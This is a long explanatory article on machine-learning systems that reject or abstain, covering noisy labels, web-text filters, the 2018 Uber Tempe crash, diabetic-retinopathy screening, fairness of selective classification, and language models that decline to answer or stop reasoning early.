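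On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training labels changed at random, always choosing the examples with the highest loss gave a final accuracy of 28%, choosing at random gave 85%, and choosing by reducible holdout loss gave 91%. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million web images with unreliable labels, reducible holdout loss reached 69% accuracy after 2 passes through the data, while random selection took 30 passes.

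The method fails if the second model was not trained on any examples from the rare group, as the last row of the table shows. The model's loss on the rare case is then high, and the case scores even lower than the wrong label. Small groups are easily missed. If a group has five examples among 10,000 and the developer sets aside a random 10% for the second model, there is a 59% chance that the 10% includes none of the five. The method also fails if both data sets contain the same mistake. If every annotator labels Ж as 8, the second model learns to do the same, and the wrong label scores as high as a learnable rare case.

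Mindermann and colleagues saw a mild form of the first problem on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80 of the 100 classes kept only 6% of their images. Their method chose somewhat fewer images from these classes than random selection did. They consider this desirable when the classes are just as rare where the model is used, but warn that it could harm minority groups, and suggest using a holdout set without that imbalance.

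### Objects that nobody labeled

Object detectors can learn to ignore new objects because of how people label their training pictures. Suppose a street scene includes a dog, but the labels cover only cars and pedestrians. Training then penalizes the detector for treating the dog as an object instead of as background, like the road and sky. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) points out that the training data may already contain many unknown objects, which the detector then learns as background. The background class can therefore reject the objects a developer would most want to know about.

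*Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) describes the same bias in detectors designed to find unknown objects. They find unknown objects that look like known ones, but tend to treat other unknown objects as background. A better confidence score doesn't fix this, because a detector must pick out a region before it can label it as unknown. *Open-set object detection* (2024) notes that several methods only classify already detected objects as known or unknown.

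*Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that finds likely unlabeled objects in the background of the training pictures, labels them "unknown" automatically, and trains the detector with an extra class for them. The dog then counts as an unknown object while the road stays background. The method needs no new labels from people, but it only helps with objects it finds.

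### Filters on web text

Developers who train language models on web text use automatic filters to remove junk and sort pages by language. Small languages are difficult to filter for because even a very accurate filter can wrongly accept more pages than the language has. Suppose 10,000 of 100 million pages are in a small language, and a filter recognizes 99% of them but wrongly accepts 0.1% of all other pages. In a test where half the pages are in the language, 99.9% of the accepted pages would be correct. Across the 100 million pages, the filter would accept 9,900 correct pages and about 100,000 wrong ones, so only about 9% would be correct.

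*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large multilingual data set, explains that the problem is worst when a small language has a close relative with far more text. A common remedy is to keep only pages that contain enough words from a list for the small language. A stricter filter can remove genuine pages too, particularly if their spelling differs from the list. The FineWeb2 developers asked native speakers of Gilaki, Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic to check a random sample of 2,000 documents.

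A language filter can also assign a page to the wrong language. *ConLID* (2025) tested its own identifier and found that, for the languages it identified poorly, most errors assigned the text to a language with more data. The identifier also confused closely related languages. For example, 60% of its errors on Chimborazo Highland Quichua labeled the text as Southern Pastaza Quechua, another Quechuan language of Ecuador. Results on clean text may not show how common these errors are on the web. *CommonLID* (2026) re-evaluates leading identifiers on web data.

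*KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) shows how much usable text a filter can remove. It searched documents that FineWeb2 had identified as French-based Creoles but removed for doubtful quality. The documents that passed the paper's own filter nearly doubled the Haitian and Mauritian collections. For Lesser Antillean Creole, more than nine times as many documents passed from the removed set as from FineWeb2's clean set. In several languages, only a small share of the removed documents passed, so most of the removals may well have been right. The paper's filter was also automatic, so some junk may remain. The recovery was possible only because FineWeb2 had kept the rejected documents separately instead of deleting them.

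A quality filter trained to distinguish sources considered high quality from general web text can give well-written text a low score if its dialect is rare in those sources. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, examines 16 automatic filters, including one of this kind. It is also hard to measure how much of a dialect a filter removes, because that requires identifying the dialect first. When annotators disagreed with a classifier's African American Language labels, they found that many of the texts were in other varieties of English.

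### The Antarctic ozone readings

In August 1984, NASA's ozone team began processing satellite readings from October 1983. The software flagged readings below a quality-control limit, and far more than usual were below it. The team noticed the increase and investigated it, according to RealClimate (2017), which cites statements from team members Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters. These first-hand accounts differ from the popular story that NASA's software deleted the evidence of the ozone hole.

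The team first suspected a faulty sensor. Their only public source of current Antarctic measurements to check against was the South Pole station, which reported about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead. This cast doubt on the much lower satellite readings. But the satellite's readings were normal outside the polar vortex, the winds that circle Antarctica in winter, which made a general sensor fault less likely. In May 1985, before NASA had published the low readings, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone loss based on ground measurements.

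Bhartia and McPeters had an interest in how others see the episode, but there is independent evidence that NASA kept the readings. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, says that satellite measurements soon confirmed the loss and showed that it had covered a large area around the South Pole every spring since the early 1980s. Nobody could have shown this without the earlier readings. The flag and the conflicting South Pole measurement may still have delayed the discovery.

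### Keeping suspect examples as a reject class

Developers can keep suspect training examples and use them to teach a model what to reject. *Null-Labelling*, by Denham, Pears and Naeem, assigns the label "null" to examples that a classifier is likely to get wrong, trains a classifier on the relabeled data, and repeats the process. The final classifier rejects new inputs that it assigns to the null class.

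Null-labelling is meant for wrong labels that follow a pattern. For example, if one clinic often confuses two diseases, the classifier can learn to reject cases with the features typical of that clinic's errors. Denham and colleagues show that a confidence threshold can't learn such relationships, and report that null-labelling gives a better tradeoff between error and coverage. Their models also show which features are associated with wrong labels, so a developer could trace the errors to the clinic.

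The null class can still mix mislabeled examples with rare ones. In the set of 10,000, all 800 high-loss examples might end up in it, and the deployed classifier would then reject the whole rare group. But rejecting the group is usually better than misclassifying it with high confidence, and someone can still check the examples and relabel them, as with Thulasidasan and colleagues' mislabeled monkeys.

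Zhang and colleagues use rejected cases to decide what else to measure. In the health-center example, their method would work like this:

1. Train a model with a reject option on the existing records. If it has to reject too many cases to be accurate, suspect that the records contain a hidden class.
2. Try each possible new measurement, such as a CT scan, on a small sample of patients. Train a new model with each one and keep the measurement that gives the lowest combined cost of errors and rejections.
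3. In use, accept the first model's confident answers and take the new measurement only for the cases it rejects. A person examines those that the second model also rejects.

The scan could show that some patients recorded as having asthma have something else. But Zhang and colleagues assume the first model's confident answers are correct, so a patient whose cancer looks exactly like typical asthma would never get the scan.

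## What happens to rejected inputs in use

A reject category prevents harm only if rejection leads to something useful. In Zhang and colleagues' plan for health centers, rejecting a patient with lung cancer would help little more than misdiagnosing them with asthma if no scan or examination followed.

| Next step | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | A specialist examines the patient | The specialist's time and the patient's wait |
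| Second measurement | A nurse takes another photograph | More time or equipment, and the new photograph may be no better |
| Safe default | A car slows down for an object it can't identify | Unnecessary stops, which can be dangerous in traffic |
| Silent discarding | The software drops the image and nobody follows up | None for the operator, but the patient may go untreated |

Suppose a developer using Chow's rule sets the loss for a rejection at 0.1, assuming that a specialist will see every rejected patient. If nobody does, rejecting an ill patient does as much harm as a missed diagnosis, and the threshold is wrong. Selective error won't reveal this, because it leaves out rejected patients.

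### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

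The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", a reject category for unknown objects. It predicted where an object would go from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label, such as following a lane. But whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It gave "other" objects no goal and predicted that they would stay still. It did not treat such an object as a possible obstacle unless the object was already directly in the car's path.

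The car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman. The system then recorded these labels and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and following the left lane |
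| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels were a classification failure. The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away, but the system never labeled her as a pedestrian. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the system did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had continuously labeled as a pedestrian.

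The system failed to act on an unidentified object because it ignored the woman's earlier positions and assumed that an "other" object would stay still. A system doesn't need a label to predict a collision. If something is 6 meters to the left of a car's path and moves right at 1.5 meters per second, it will reach the path in 4 seconds, whether it is a person or a rolling shopping cart. When the system labeled the woman "other" for the last time, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking.

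Slowing down for an object that kept changing labels would have been a safer default, and the car had time to stop. The system normally limited braking to 7 m/s² and increased it by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 meters to stop. The Volvo was still more than 42 meters away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system classified the woman as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay in the next lane.

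The system recognized the danger but delayed braking. It correctly predicted 1.2 seconds before impact that the pedestrian would be in the car's path. Avoiding her required a maneuver beyond the system's normal limits, and Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases. This delay gave the system time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber did not allow hard braking that would only make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown.

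Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking. But Uber's solution relied almost entirely on the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact.

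Volvo's emergency braking could have provided a backup, but Uber disabled it during autonomous driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

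After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when a crash is unavoidable. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the newer software. Uber reported that this software labeled the woman correctly and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Because the label was correct, the test doesn't show how the software would have responded if it had labeled her an unknown object.

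### Eye photographs that the software cannot grade

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Screening programs check for it by photographing the eyes of people with diabetes. Some photographs are ungradable, meaning they are too dark, blurred or obstructed to assess reliably.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand used Google's screening software in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The software rejected photographs below a certain quality. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at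 another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs. They were especially frustrated when the software rejected a photograph in which they saw no sign of disease.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The photographs of 150 patients are ungradable, and 30 of these patients are ill. The software's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, is 95% on gradable photographs, so it finds 66.5 of the other 70. The total number of ill patients found depends on what the clinic does about the 150:

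| What happens to the 150 patients | Ill patients found, out of 100 | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows up | 66.5 | None |
| A specialist examines all of them | 96.5 | 150 examinations |
| The clinic refers all of them, but only 60% go | 84.5 | 90 examinations |
| A nurse retakes the photographs and refers those still ungradable | 95.75 | 150 photographs and 50 examinations |

The table assumes that specialists recognize every ill patient they examine and that new photographs are gradable for 100 of the 150 patients, including 15 of the 30 who are ill. In the first row, the developer can report 95% sensitivity even though the clinic misses a third of its ill patients.

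In this example, 20% of the patients with ungradable photographs are ill, compared with about 8% of the rest. Evidence is mixed on whether eyes with ungradable photographs are more often diseased in practice.

- *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* examined 412 eyes whose photographs were ungradable. About 24% had retinopathy, compared with 22% of all participants. But 69% had a clouded lens, and 37 eyes needed urgent cataract surgery.
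- *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* followed up 799 patients in a program for American Indians and Alaska Natives who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable photograph. Disease that threatened their sight was not substantially more common than among other patients, although milder disease may have been.
- *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people with ungradable photographs at their first screening. At the next one, 10% had retinopathy, 62% did not and 28% were ungradable again.

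In the Scottish study, the share of the whole group with retinopathy could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the people with a second ungradable photograph had it, to 38%, if all of them did. The American study has a similar gap because it covers only patients who came back for an examination.

Even if ungradable patients are ill no more often than others, a clinic can't safely drop them. If 15 of the 150 were ill instead of 30, the software would find 80.75 of the 100 ill patients, still far below 95. Cataracts are another reason for follow-up, because a clouded lens can make a photograph useless for detecting retinopathy but is also a sign of a treatable disease.

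Researchers can also exclude patients whose images are ungradable before they calculate a system's accuracy. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports a study in Liberia in which researchers photographed 1,589 people, and 26.7% of the images were ungradable. The researchers then excluded people with certain eye conditions that prevented good photographs, which left 1,357. Accuracy figures for those 1,357 people can't show how well the camera would work for the people excluded.

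The later Thai trial described in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* treated an ungradable image as a reason for referral, and specialists also checked every image. It referred 31.5% of its 7,651 patients for all reasons combined. This approach is much safer than dropping patients whose images are rejected, but checking every image takes specialist time that the software could otherwise save.

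### Who gets rejected, and who gets the wrong answers

Some groups of patients have their images rejected more often than others. In *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, people with an ungradable scan or photograph were older, lived in more deprived areas and were more likely to be non-White than people whose images were all gradable. They also had higher rates of every medical condition the researchers considered. *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* reports a strong link between age and poor image quality, and warns that results from small studies of younger people don't apply to screening programs where many patients are over 60. If every rejection sends the patient to another clinic, older and poorer patients will have to make more of these trips.

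Rejecting inputs can also widen the accuracy gap between groups on the inputs that remain. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested ordinary networks with a softmax threshold on five data sets. As the networks rejected more inputs, average accuracy on the remaining inputs rose on all five, but accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose less than for the others or even fell.

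In the MultiNLI data set, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and networks tend to rely on negation words such as "not". When the network answered every input, its accuracy was 65% for the worst group and 77% for the next worst. When it answered only half of the inputs, its accuracy on those was 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the network rejected more inputs.

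Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence score for a correct answer and minus the confidence score for a wrong one. A threshold removes the answers with margins close to zero and keeps both extremes, the confident correct answers and the confident mistakes. Suppose the margins of three groups follow bell curves of the same width, with a standard deviation of 1 but different averages, and the system rejects everything with a confidence below 1:

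| Average margin | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy with rejection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Most of the third group's answers are wrong, and the confident ones are wrong more often than the rest. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including bell curves, as the threshold increases, accuracy rises steadily if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below. This fits CelebA, where the network was right less than half the time for the worst group.

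They also compared each network with an imaginary one that makes the same total numbers of correct and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. For example, if a system kept 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones in every group, group accuracies of 65% and 77% would rise to about 85% and 91%, narrowing the gap. Real networks did substantially worse on the worst group than the imaginary ones, because too many of their confident mistakes were in that group.

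The hidden errors can affect the people who most need an answer. Jones and colleagues tested a network that detects fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect tubes. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. If the network classifies them as healthy with high confidence, no human will review their X-rays.

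Jones and colleagues tested a remedy called Group DRO, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss. The groups then had similar accuracy before rejection, and the worst group's accuracy rose as the network rejected more, though small gaps remained on two data sets. The method needs group labels for the training data, and wrong labels can weaken it badly, as Jo and colleagues found on Waterbirds. It also can't help a group that developers have already dropped from training as noise. A system could still give each group equally accurate answers while rejecting one group's inputs far more often, and Jones and colleagues leave open how to weigh such differences in coverage.

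### Sending cases to people

Deferral is worthwhile when the person is likely to do better than the model. Chow's rule uses one cost for every rejection, but people find some inputs much harder than others. Jones and colleagues mention several methods from 2019 and 2020 that learn to defer the inputs people are more likely to get right. If an error costs 1, m is the model's top probability, h is the person's chance of error on this input and c is the cost of the person's time, the system should defer when

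1 − m > h + c

Suppose the penalty for consulting a specialist, c, is 0.03, and h is the specialist's chance of error. On a badly blurred photograph, the software has a 30% chance of error and the specialist has a 40% chance. On a sharp photograph with a small, unusual spot, the software has a 10% chance of error and the specialist has a 2% chance. Chow's rule with a fixed rejection penalty of 0.2 would send the blurred photograph to the specialist and let the software classify the sharp one, for a total expected loss of (0.03 + 0.40) + 0.10 = 0.53. Deferring only the sharp photograph would reduce the total to 0.30 + (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.35. For the blurred photograph, taking a new one would probably be better than accepting either answer. To estimate h, developers need records of how people have judged similar inputs, and the estimates may be wrong for a different group of specialists.

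People sometimes disagree about which cases to reject. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader marked 105 images as ungradable. A second grader could grade 46 of them and a third could grade 34. Among the images with a recorded result, the second found no retinopathy in 34 of 45, and the third in 12 of 26. The two graders' sets of images were partly different, which may explain some of the gap, but a patient's result could clearly depend on who reviewed the photograph.

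The same person can also give different answers about the same input. The two graders in *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* graded the same images twice without seeing their earlier results. Their agreement with their own earlier grades was 0.69 and 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A developer who treats the reviewer's answer as certain will therefore overestimate the benefit of deferral.

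The time available to respond also matters. A specialist can study a deferred photograph for several minutes, but Uber's operator was supposed to notice a problem and take over within about a second, after the car had driven itself for many minutes. The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system that usually works. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether they were watching the road. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

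Too many rejections can overwhelm the people who handle them. When Google's software arrived, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and the government wanted to screen 60% of those people each year. If one patient in five had an ungradable photograph, there would be 540,000 referrals a year, or 2,700 per specialist. Each specialist would have to see about 11 of these patients every working day, in addition to those whose photographs show disease. If a clinic can examine 100 referred patients a day but receives 120, the queue grows by 20 a day until patients give up or the clinic stops following up.

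Relaxing the standard for image quality can reduce the work that rejections create. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and changing the model to handle imperfect images better. Thresholds may also need adjusting at each site. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 breast-screening sites in London, where researchers monitored how many women the system would call back and adjusted its thresholds during the study. The system's results did not affect the women's care, so the researchers could find suitable thresholds before anyone depended on them.

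Well-chosen deferral can also reduce total work. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a Scottish evaluation in which software could have cut manual grading to about 44% of screenings while detecting 96.6% of observable disease. The evaluation used past records, so it doesn't show how graders would perform if they saw only the cases the software passed on.

### Using rejection to deny service

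Someone who controls a model can also misuse its reject category. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that they can manipulate the model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people service while its accuracy stays high.

For example, a lender might want to avoid applicants from one neighborhood without openly refusing them. Its model correctly predicts whether they will repay in 95% of cases. The lender retrains the model to make the same predictions for these applicants but report only 60% confidence, and then rejects every prediction below 80% confidence as "too uncertain". Accuracy measured without rejection doesn't change, and the error rate on the remaining predictions may look excellent. The applicants wait for a manual review that may never happen, and the lender can present this as caution.

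A calibration check can expose the trick. If the 60% confidence were accurate, the model would be right for about 120 of 200 such applicants, but an auditor would find about 190 correct predictions. Rabanser combines this kind of audit with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove it followed the agreed calculation without revealing the model. Without the proof, the lender could show the auditor a well-calibrated model and use a different one on its customers. The audit data must include enough people from the affected neighborhood, because a check of average calibration could miss a problem that affects only 1% of applicants.

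This check finds artificial uncertainty, but not every unfair rejection. If the lender's model predicts repayment poorly in one neighborhood because the training data contained few people from it, 60% confidence may be accurate, but the applicants still get no answer. An auditor would therefore also need to compare coverage between groups and find out what happened to the rejected applications.

### Turning rejected inputs into new classes

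Rejected inputs can show developers what a model has yet to learn, but only if the system keeps them. A useful log contains the original input, the model's scores and features, the reason for the rejection, the software version and the result of any follow-up. The NTSB could work out why Uber's system failed because the car had recorded each label and predicted path along with the sensor data.

Suppose a digit reader at a mail center rejects 2,000 images a week, and 40 of them are Cyrillic letters. A person who checks 50 images at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one letter, but could dismiss a single one as a scribble. If a program first sorts the images into 20 groups with similar features, the person can look at ten from each group and may find several letters together. Other groups might contain sevens with a bar through the stem, or digits with the same dark streak across them.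 The digit reader needs new classes for the letters and more training examples of barred sevens labeled as sevens, and the scanner probably needs cleaning.

The grouping depends on the features. A network trained only to separate digits may give very different letters similar features, or split the same letter across several groups. Features from a network trained on a wider range of images could work better.

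Inputs that are rejected as a group may belong to known classes that the available measurements can't separate, rather than to a new class, so Zhang and colleagues look for a new measurement. They give the example of a new type of aircraft that people kept labeling as older types until the detector's poor results made them suspicious.

Testing every possible measurement can be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues drop the weaker ones early. With eight candidates and money for 2,400 tests, an even split would give each candidate 300. Their method instead uses three rounds of 800 tests:

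1. Test all eight candidates on 100 patients each and keep the best four.
2. Test those four on 200 more patients each and keep the best two.
3. Test those two on 400 more patients each and choose the better one.

The chosen measurement then has results from 700 patients instead of 300, so there is more data to train the new model. A measurement that only helps with a rare disease could still lose in the first round, because 100 patients may include hardly anyone who has it.

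Once people have confirmed and labeled a new class, developers can retrain the model and run it on the old log. They should check a sample of the inputs it now classifies and set the threshold again on recent examples, because adding a class changes the scores of the others. Safety-critical systems need a safe default until the new class is ready. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks. A log of "other" objects, grouped by how they moved, might well have shown the same pattern before the crash.

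A log of rejections omits unfamiliar inputs that the model answers with high confidence, so developers also need to review some accepted inputs. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation for the English eye-screening program in which people would check every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones. In the example of 1,000 patients, the software wrongly clears 3.5 ill patients with gradable photographs, so a 10% check would find about one such patient for every 3,000 people screened.

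## Language and speech models that can decline to answer

A language model usually has no separate output for rejection. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and "I don't know" is one of many replies it could write. It can also decline by replying with a question, or answer part of a request and add a warning. To measure coverage, researchers must first decide which replies count as rejections.

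A model can have several good reasons to decline:

| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What was the name of the first person to use fire? | Say that no record exists |
| The question is unclear or incomplete | How much of a drug should I give my dog, at 5 mg per kilogram? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| The model lacks the fact | When is this little-known researcher's birthday? | Say "I don't know", or search |

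With more knowledge, a model could answer the birthday question, but it would still have to decline the fire question and ask about the dog. The dog question comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline when they should.

Refusing a harmful request is different from declining a question the model can't answer. A model that refuses to explain how to steal a car may be fully able to do so. If a test counted such refusals as rejections, a strict model would appear to be good at detecting when it can't answer.

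### Confidence scores for whole answers

A threshold on a confidence score is harder to use with free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the model assigns a probability of 30% to each of "1932", "In 1932" and "It opened in 1932". The total probability for that year is 90%, but a threshold of 50% on the probability of a single reply would reject all three.

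One solution is to compare what the answers mean. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple method that needs no training. The model answers a question twice, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. The test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The shares of wrong answers in this table follow from the scores in the paper:

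| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every 100 questions, the check removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, which probably accounts for most of the errors that remained. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

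Another kind of score measures how well written evidence supports an answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) use a language model to split a scientific claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, then scores how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition, and the system declines to answer if this score is below a threshold. Neither model needs retraining. The paper reports that the method greatly reduced errors at moderate coverage for six language models.

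But a score based on the clearest condition can be high even when there is little evidence about another condition. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure in children. The evidence strongly supports the condition that the drug lowers blood pressure (support 0.95, contradiction 0.02), but includes almost nothing about children (support 0.10, contradiction 0.08). The confidence score is still 0.93. For yes-or-no questions, the system answers "yes" if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none, so it would answer "yes" here with high confidence.

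### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also teach a model to say "I don't know" by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They ask it a set of questions and train it to give that reply to the ones it gets wrong. In R-Tuning, a variant that Hanning Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, each training answer ends with "I am sure" if the model had answered the question correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not.

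Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it declines 300 of the 400 it used to get wrong, but also 60 of the 600 it used to get right. Selective error falls from 40% to about 16%, but correct answers also fall from 600 to 540.

The training examples have to match what the particular model knows. Training it to decline a question it can answer teaches it to withhold knowledge, while training it to state a fact it doesn't know may teach it to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced hallucinations (plausible false statements) but later increased them.

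A model that learns to decline for one reason may not decline for another. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of the language model Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example conversations generally made the model better at declining, but much worse at it when a question left out necessary context. They suggest that the training conversations contained too few questions of this kind.

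A model can also decline by using a dedicated "I don't know" token. Roi Cohen and three colleagues proposed a version in 2024. Normally, training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to the correct next token. In their method, if the model's top choice is wrong, training also rewards it for putting some probability on the "I don't know" token. This share is larger when the correct token is further behind the top one. The token resembles the extra class in an image classifier, except that the model can choose it at any point in the text. Cohen and colleagues reported that the model could express uncertainty where it used to make mistakes, but lost a small amount of knowledge. The token's probability can also serve as a confidence score, which avoids the problem of different wordings.

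Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested a related method. They fine-tuned models with one token for "abstain" and another for "do not abstain", and used the tokens' scores to decide which math problems to reject. Rejecting problems this way often did not make the remaining answers more accurate. The decision came before the model started on a problem or at a fixed point soon after, when there may be little sign yet of whether the solution will work.

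### Stopping partway through reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Davidov and colleagues' own method watches this reasoning and stops it when a right answer becomes unlikely:

1. Let the model solve many problems. Record its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes at each token, and whether each final answer was right.
2. Train a small network, called a probe, to predict from any hidden state whether the final answer will be right.
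3. In use, run the probe at every token and stop the model if the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold.

Only the probe needs training. The threshold is the value of declining as a fraction of the value of a right answer. If passing a problem to a person is worth 0.3 times as much as a right answer, the model should continue as long as its chance of success is at least 30%.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are exact, this rule never does worse on average than letting the model finish every time. It can do worse than a single check at a later point, because a model sometimes recovers from a bad start. A solution whose chance of success drops to 25% at token 50 might rise back to 80% by token 100, but the rule would already have stopped it.

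They tested two small models on school math problems and on much harder problems from olympiads. The first and last columns of figures give shares of all problems:

| Model and problems | Right without rejection | Rejected | Accuracy of remaining answers | Right with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, school | 87% | 10% | 92% | 83% |
| Phi-3, olympiad | 16% | 90% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, olympiad | 43% | 90% | 91% | 9% |

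At the same rejection rate on the olympiad problems, the best competing methods reached 34% accuracy for Phi-3 and 75% for Qwen. The probe's ranking is clearly better, but rejecting 90% of the problems leaves only 10% to answer, so the share of all problems that Qwen gets right falls from 43% to 9%. On the school problems, about four in ten of the solutions that the probe stopped would have been right.

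Stopping early also saves computation, since the stop came on average in the first half of the reasoning. A probe trained on school problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on olympiad problems, so it seems to detect general signs that a solution is failing.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers attribute this behavior to how developers train and test language models.

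Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues link the errors it makes to a classification problem. They imagine a mixture of half true statements and half false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. For a model that is well calibrated after pretraining, they prove roughly that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying

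This assumes that there are far more ways to be wrong than right. For example, a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the others, so if it has to classify statements of the birthday as true or false, it does no better than chance and gets about half of them wrong. If it writes a date itself, the date will almost certainly be wrong.

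Rare facts cause the same problem. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These facts resemble Feldman's one-time examples. The limit applies to a model straight after pretraining, and later training can teach the model to decline instead of inventing a birthday.

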